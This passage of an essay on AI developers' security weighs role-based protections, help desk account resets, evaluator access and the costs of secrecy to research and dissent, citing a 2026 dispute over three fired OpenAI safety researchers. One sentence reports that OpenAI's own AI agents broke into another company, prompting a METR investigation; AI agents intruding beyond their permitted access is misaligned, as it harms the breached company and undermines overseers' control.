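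Protections should depend on how many people hold a job. Suppose a developer has 15 identity engineers and 800 researchers. It can give the 15 engineers separate computers for administration, require a second approval for every change they make to permissions, and meet them in person before replacing a lost key. Doing all that for the 800 researchers would be expensive. Yet if a campaign targets all of them and each has only a 1% chance of complying, at least one almost certainly will. The developer should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control a researcher's account, and limit what one account can do. For example, researchers can run experiments on a model through a system that doesn't let them copy its weights.

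The help desk is probably the cheapest place to start. Suppose the developer bars help desk agents from resetting accounts with access to the weights or most of the training code, and sends those requests to a small team that checks identity in person. If that stops attackers from reaching the weights through the help desk and cuts the chance of losing training methods from 8% to 2%, the expected harm from a deceived agent falls from $28 million to $11 million.

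Evaluators and contractors need the same rules as employees for whatever they can open, but their access should be temporary. An evaluator's account, for example, can expire when the test ends. The developer should also ask how the evaluator's own organization restores lost accounts, because a weak help desk there could give an attacker access to an unreleased model.

### What secrecy costs research and dissent

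Restricting access slows research. If 500 researchers each wait ten minutes a day for approvals, the developer loses about 83 hours of work daily, roughly the output of ten people. Researchers who can't see each other's work may also repeat mistakes or miss useful ideas, and that loss may be larger, though nobody can measure it. The developer therefore has a good reason to put the strictest rules on copying the weights, which few people need to do, and lighter rules on reading about experiments.

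Restrictions can also silence people who think their employer is taking too much risk. This is part of the dispute over three safety researchers whose dismissal by OpenAI became public in October 2026. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company calls this a breach of trust and says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

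The three researchers OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in at another company by OpenAI's own AI agents. He says talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can be monitored, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

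The letter also warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI's statement did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule, or whether the rule was clear. The fear could be real in any case, since the remaining employees don't know the details either.

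The three researchers' work involved sharing sensitive information with outsiders, which is also what an attacker posing as an evaluator would want from them. Nobody has suggested that an impostor deceived them. But TA419 has already impersonated an AI company's employee to reach an outside analyst, and an attacker could also pose as an outsider to reach the company's staff.

To help with both problems, the developer can keep a written list of approved evaluators and the material each may see, and share that material only through accounts it has set up for them. A researcher would then have no reason to send files to someone who merely writes like an evaluator. In a later dispute, the record would also show whether the developer had permitted the exchange. This arrangement would protect dissent as well as secrets only if managers could not remove an evaluator from the list just because its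 findings were unwelcome. A board committee could review removals.

Fear also affects how quickly a developer learns of an attack. A researcher who realizes that a caller was only posing as an evaluator may hesitate to report it if colleagues have been fired for what they told a real evaluator. The developer can promise in writing that nobody will lose their job for promptly reporting that they were deceived.

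Teams that watch for insider risk should work under similar limits. Logging every attempt to copy the model weights intrudes on few people, because hardly anyone needs to copy them. If these teams also logged whom employees talk to outside the company, they would flag safety and policy staff most often, since talking to outsiders is their job, and managers would see which of them had contacted a regulator or a journalist.
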